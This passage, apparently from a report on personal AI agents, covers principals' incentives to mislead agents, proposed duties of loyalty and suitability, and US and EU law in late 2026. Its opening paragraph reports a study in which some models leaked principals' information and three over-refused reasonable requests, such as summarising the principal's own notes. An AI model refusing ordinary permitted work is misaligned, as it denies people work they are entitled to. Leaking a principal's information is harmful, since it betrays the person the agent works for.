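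Li and Shi tested 13 models on situations like this. Nine failed their principal in at most about 20% of runs. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests, such as summarising the principal's own notes. Rules that made a model leak less tended to make it refuse more, and none of the methods they tried eliminated both problems. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone and so has an interest in the subject, though the results are not favourable to such agents.

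### When honesty is the best policy

A principal might also have a reason to mislead their own agent. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, measures how strong this reason is with a quantity called within-range regret:

within-range regret = best result the principal could get from any report − result from an honest report

If it is zero, honesty is the best policy. If it is positive, the principal can do better by saying something untrue.

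Suppose a painting is worth $200 to you, and your agent bids for it in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. There is one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. Your expected gain is what you save if you win, times your chance of winning:

expected gain = (200 − bid) × bid ÷ 300

The best bid is $100, with an expected gain of $33.33. Whether you should tell the agent that the painting is worth $200 to you depends on how it turns your report into a bid:

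| Agent's rule | Bid if you are honest | Expected gain if you are honest | Best report | Within-range regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid half the reported value | $100 | $33.33 | $200 | $0 |
| Bid 40% of the reported value | $80 | $32.00 | $250 | $1.33 |
| Bid the full reported value | $200 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 |
| Bid 40%, but never more than $80 | $80 | $32.00 | $200 | $0 |

The first agent is loyal in Dube's sense, because it takes the best action available to it for someone with the value you report. The second follows a rule meant to be prudent, but you can get around it by exaggerating. With the third, if you report honestly, you pay everything the painting is worth to you. The last agent makes exaggeration useless, but only by ruling out the best bid. Dube proves that any safeguard that moves an honest principal's result away from the best one must either reward dishonesty or make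 the best result unavailable.

An agent can have zero regret without being good. One that always bids $5 gives you no reason to lie, because nothing you say changes its bid. Lying can backfire if you misjudge the agent's rule. If you tell the second agent that the painting is worth $400, it bids $160, and your expected gain falls to $21.33.

Dube also tested 25 AI models from five companies as bidders, with a rule that reduced their higher bids. Exaggeration was advantageous with every model. But Dube invented the rule and applied it without telling the models, so the test does not show that lying is advantageous with real products.

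People may learn to exaggerate their preferences if an agent adjusts what they tell it. If an investment service quietly reduces everyone's stated risk tolerance, for example, clients who find out may overstate it. The service would then have a less accurate record of what they want, and honest clients would get portfolios that are too cautious for them. Telling clients about the adjustment doesn't remove the incentive to overstate. The service would do better to choose the best portfolio it can for the risk tolerance each client states, and let the client correct the result.

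### Conflicts of interest and proposed duties

A careful interview and honest answers don't protect a principal from an agent whose operator profits from a bad choice. Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon as their main example. In 2025 the company introduced an agent that buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 it combined this agent with an assistant that draws on the shopper's purchase history. Amazon has reasons to keep shoppers in its app, to collect data on what they buy from competitors and to favour its advertisers. Shoppers can't see how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. Amazon therefore has a motive and an opportunity to steer people, but this doesn't show that it does so.

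The brief proposes a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and operate agents. The duty could not fall on the software, which has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. Nor would courts be likely to find that such a duty already exists, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, so legislators or regulators would have to create it. It would have at least four parts:

- Companies would disclose business relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
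- Their agents could not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that seriously harm users' interests.
- Companies would need informed consent to use data from the agent's work for anything except the user's instructions.
- Agents would need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

Genasci Smith and colleagues do not think disclosure is enough by itself. It helps only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and can switch to an alternative, and users may never see the options their agent rejected. They would apply the duty only to tasks a user has delegated, starting in fields such as health care and finance, where similar duties already exist. They also doubt that private lawsuits could enforce it, because steering is hard to see and usually does each person little harm, so they would have companies report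 serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

The ban on steering would probably help ordinary shoppers the most, but it would be hard to enforce. If an agent picks a hotel that pays its operator a commission, the operator can usually point to something good about the hotel. Regulators would have to look at thousands of bookings to see whether the agent chose such hotels more often than their price and quality explain. The consent requirement would be easier to check.

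### The case for a suitability rule

A perfectly loyal agent could meet all four requirements and still book the 26-hour layover, because none of them obliges it to find out what its principal wants. A rule modelled on suitability would add that obligation.

The argument for such a rule is that an agent could ask, at little expense, the questions that took a human adviser an hour. Regulators could also check the full record of the conversation, which would be better evidence than the signed forms banks relied on because it would include the questions, the answers and the options the agent showed. And a company can detect a mistake that its agent keeps making, which a single customer has no way to do.

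A suitability rule would still let agents pick whichever suitable product pays the highest commission, as financial advisers can. It would also push people to reveal more about themselves, which sellers might exploit. For a $20 purchase, answering the agent's questions could easily be more trouble than a mistake. Companies might even use the answers to shift blame to the customer.

These objections are much stronger against a rule that covers every purchase than against one that covers only decisions that are expensive and hard to reverse. A few factual questions before those decisions could prevent some of the worst mistakes with little burden. A duty of loyalty would still have to govern the choice among suitable products.

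### The law in December 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general duty of loyalty written for personal AI agents, though existing rules cover some of what agents do. A firm that uses AI to give investment advice must meet the same suitability requirements as any other adviser, but no equivalent rule applies to an agent that buys a television.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act in June 2026. It would create a federal registry of trusted agents and have them act like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 adds in *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026) that agents would need controls that let users grant and withdraw permission to act. Online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers would have to let users choose at least one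 agent provider that meets FTC standards. The bill was still a discussion draft in August, when Genasci Smith and colleagues called its future uncertain.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley instead promoted a forthcoming bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Liability for attacks would do little for someone whose agent had bought the wrong thing.

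The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its 2024 cases against AI companies concerned exaggerated marketing, such as claims about an "AI lawyer". Genasci Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agency would treat an agent's steering as unfair. State law is also unsettled. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

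On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules against manipulative design. The proposal also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues consider it an open question whether the act would protect these agents' users well (*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). The proposal has no legal force yet. When it was published, the Parliament and the Council still had to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).
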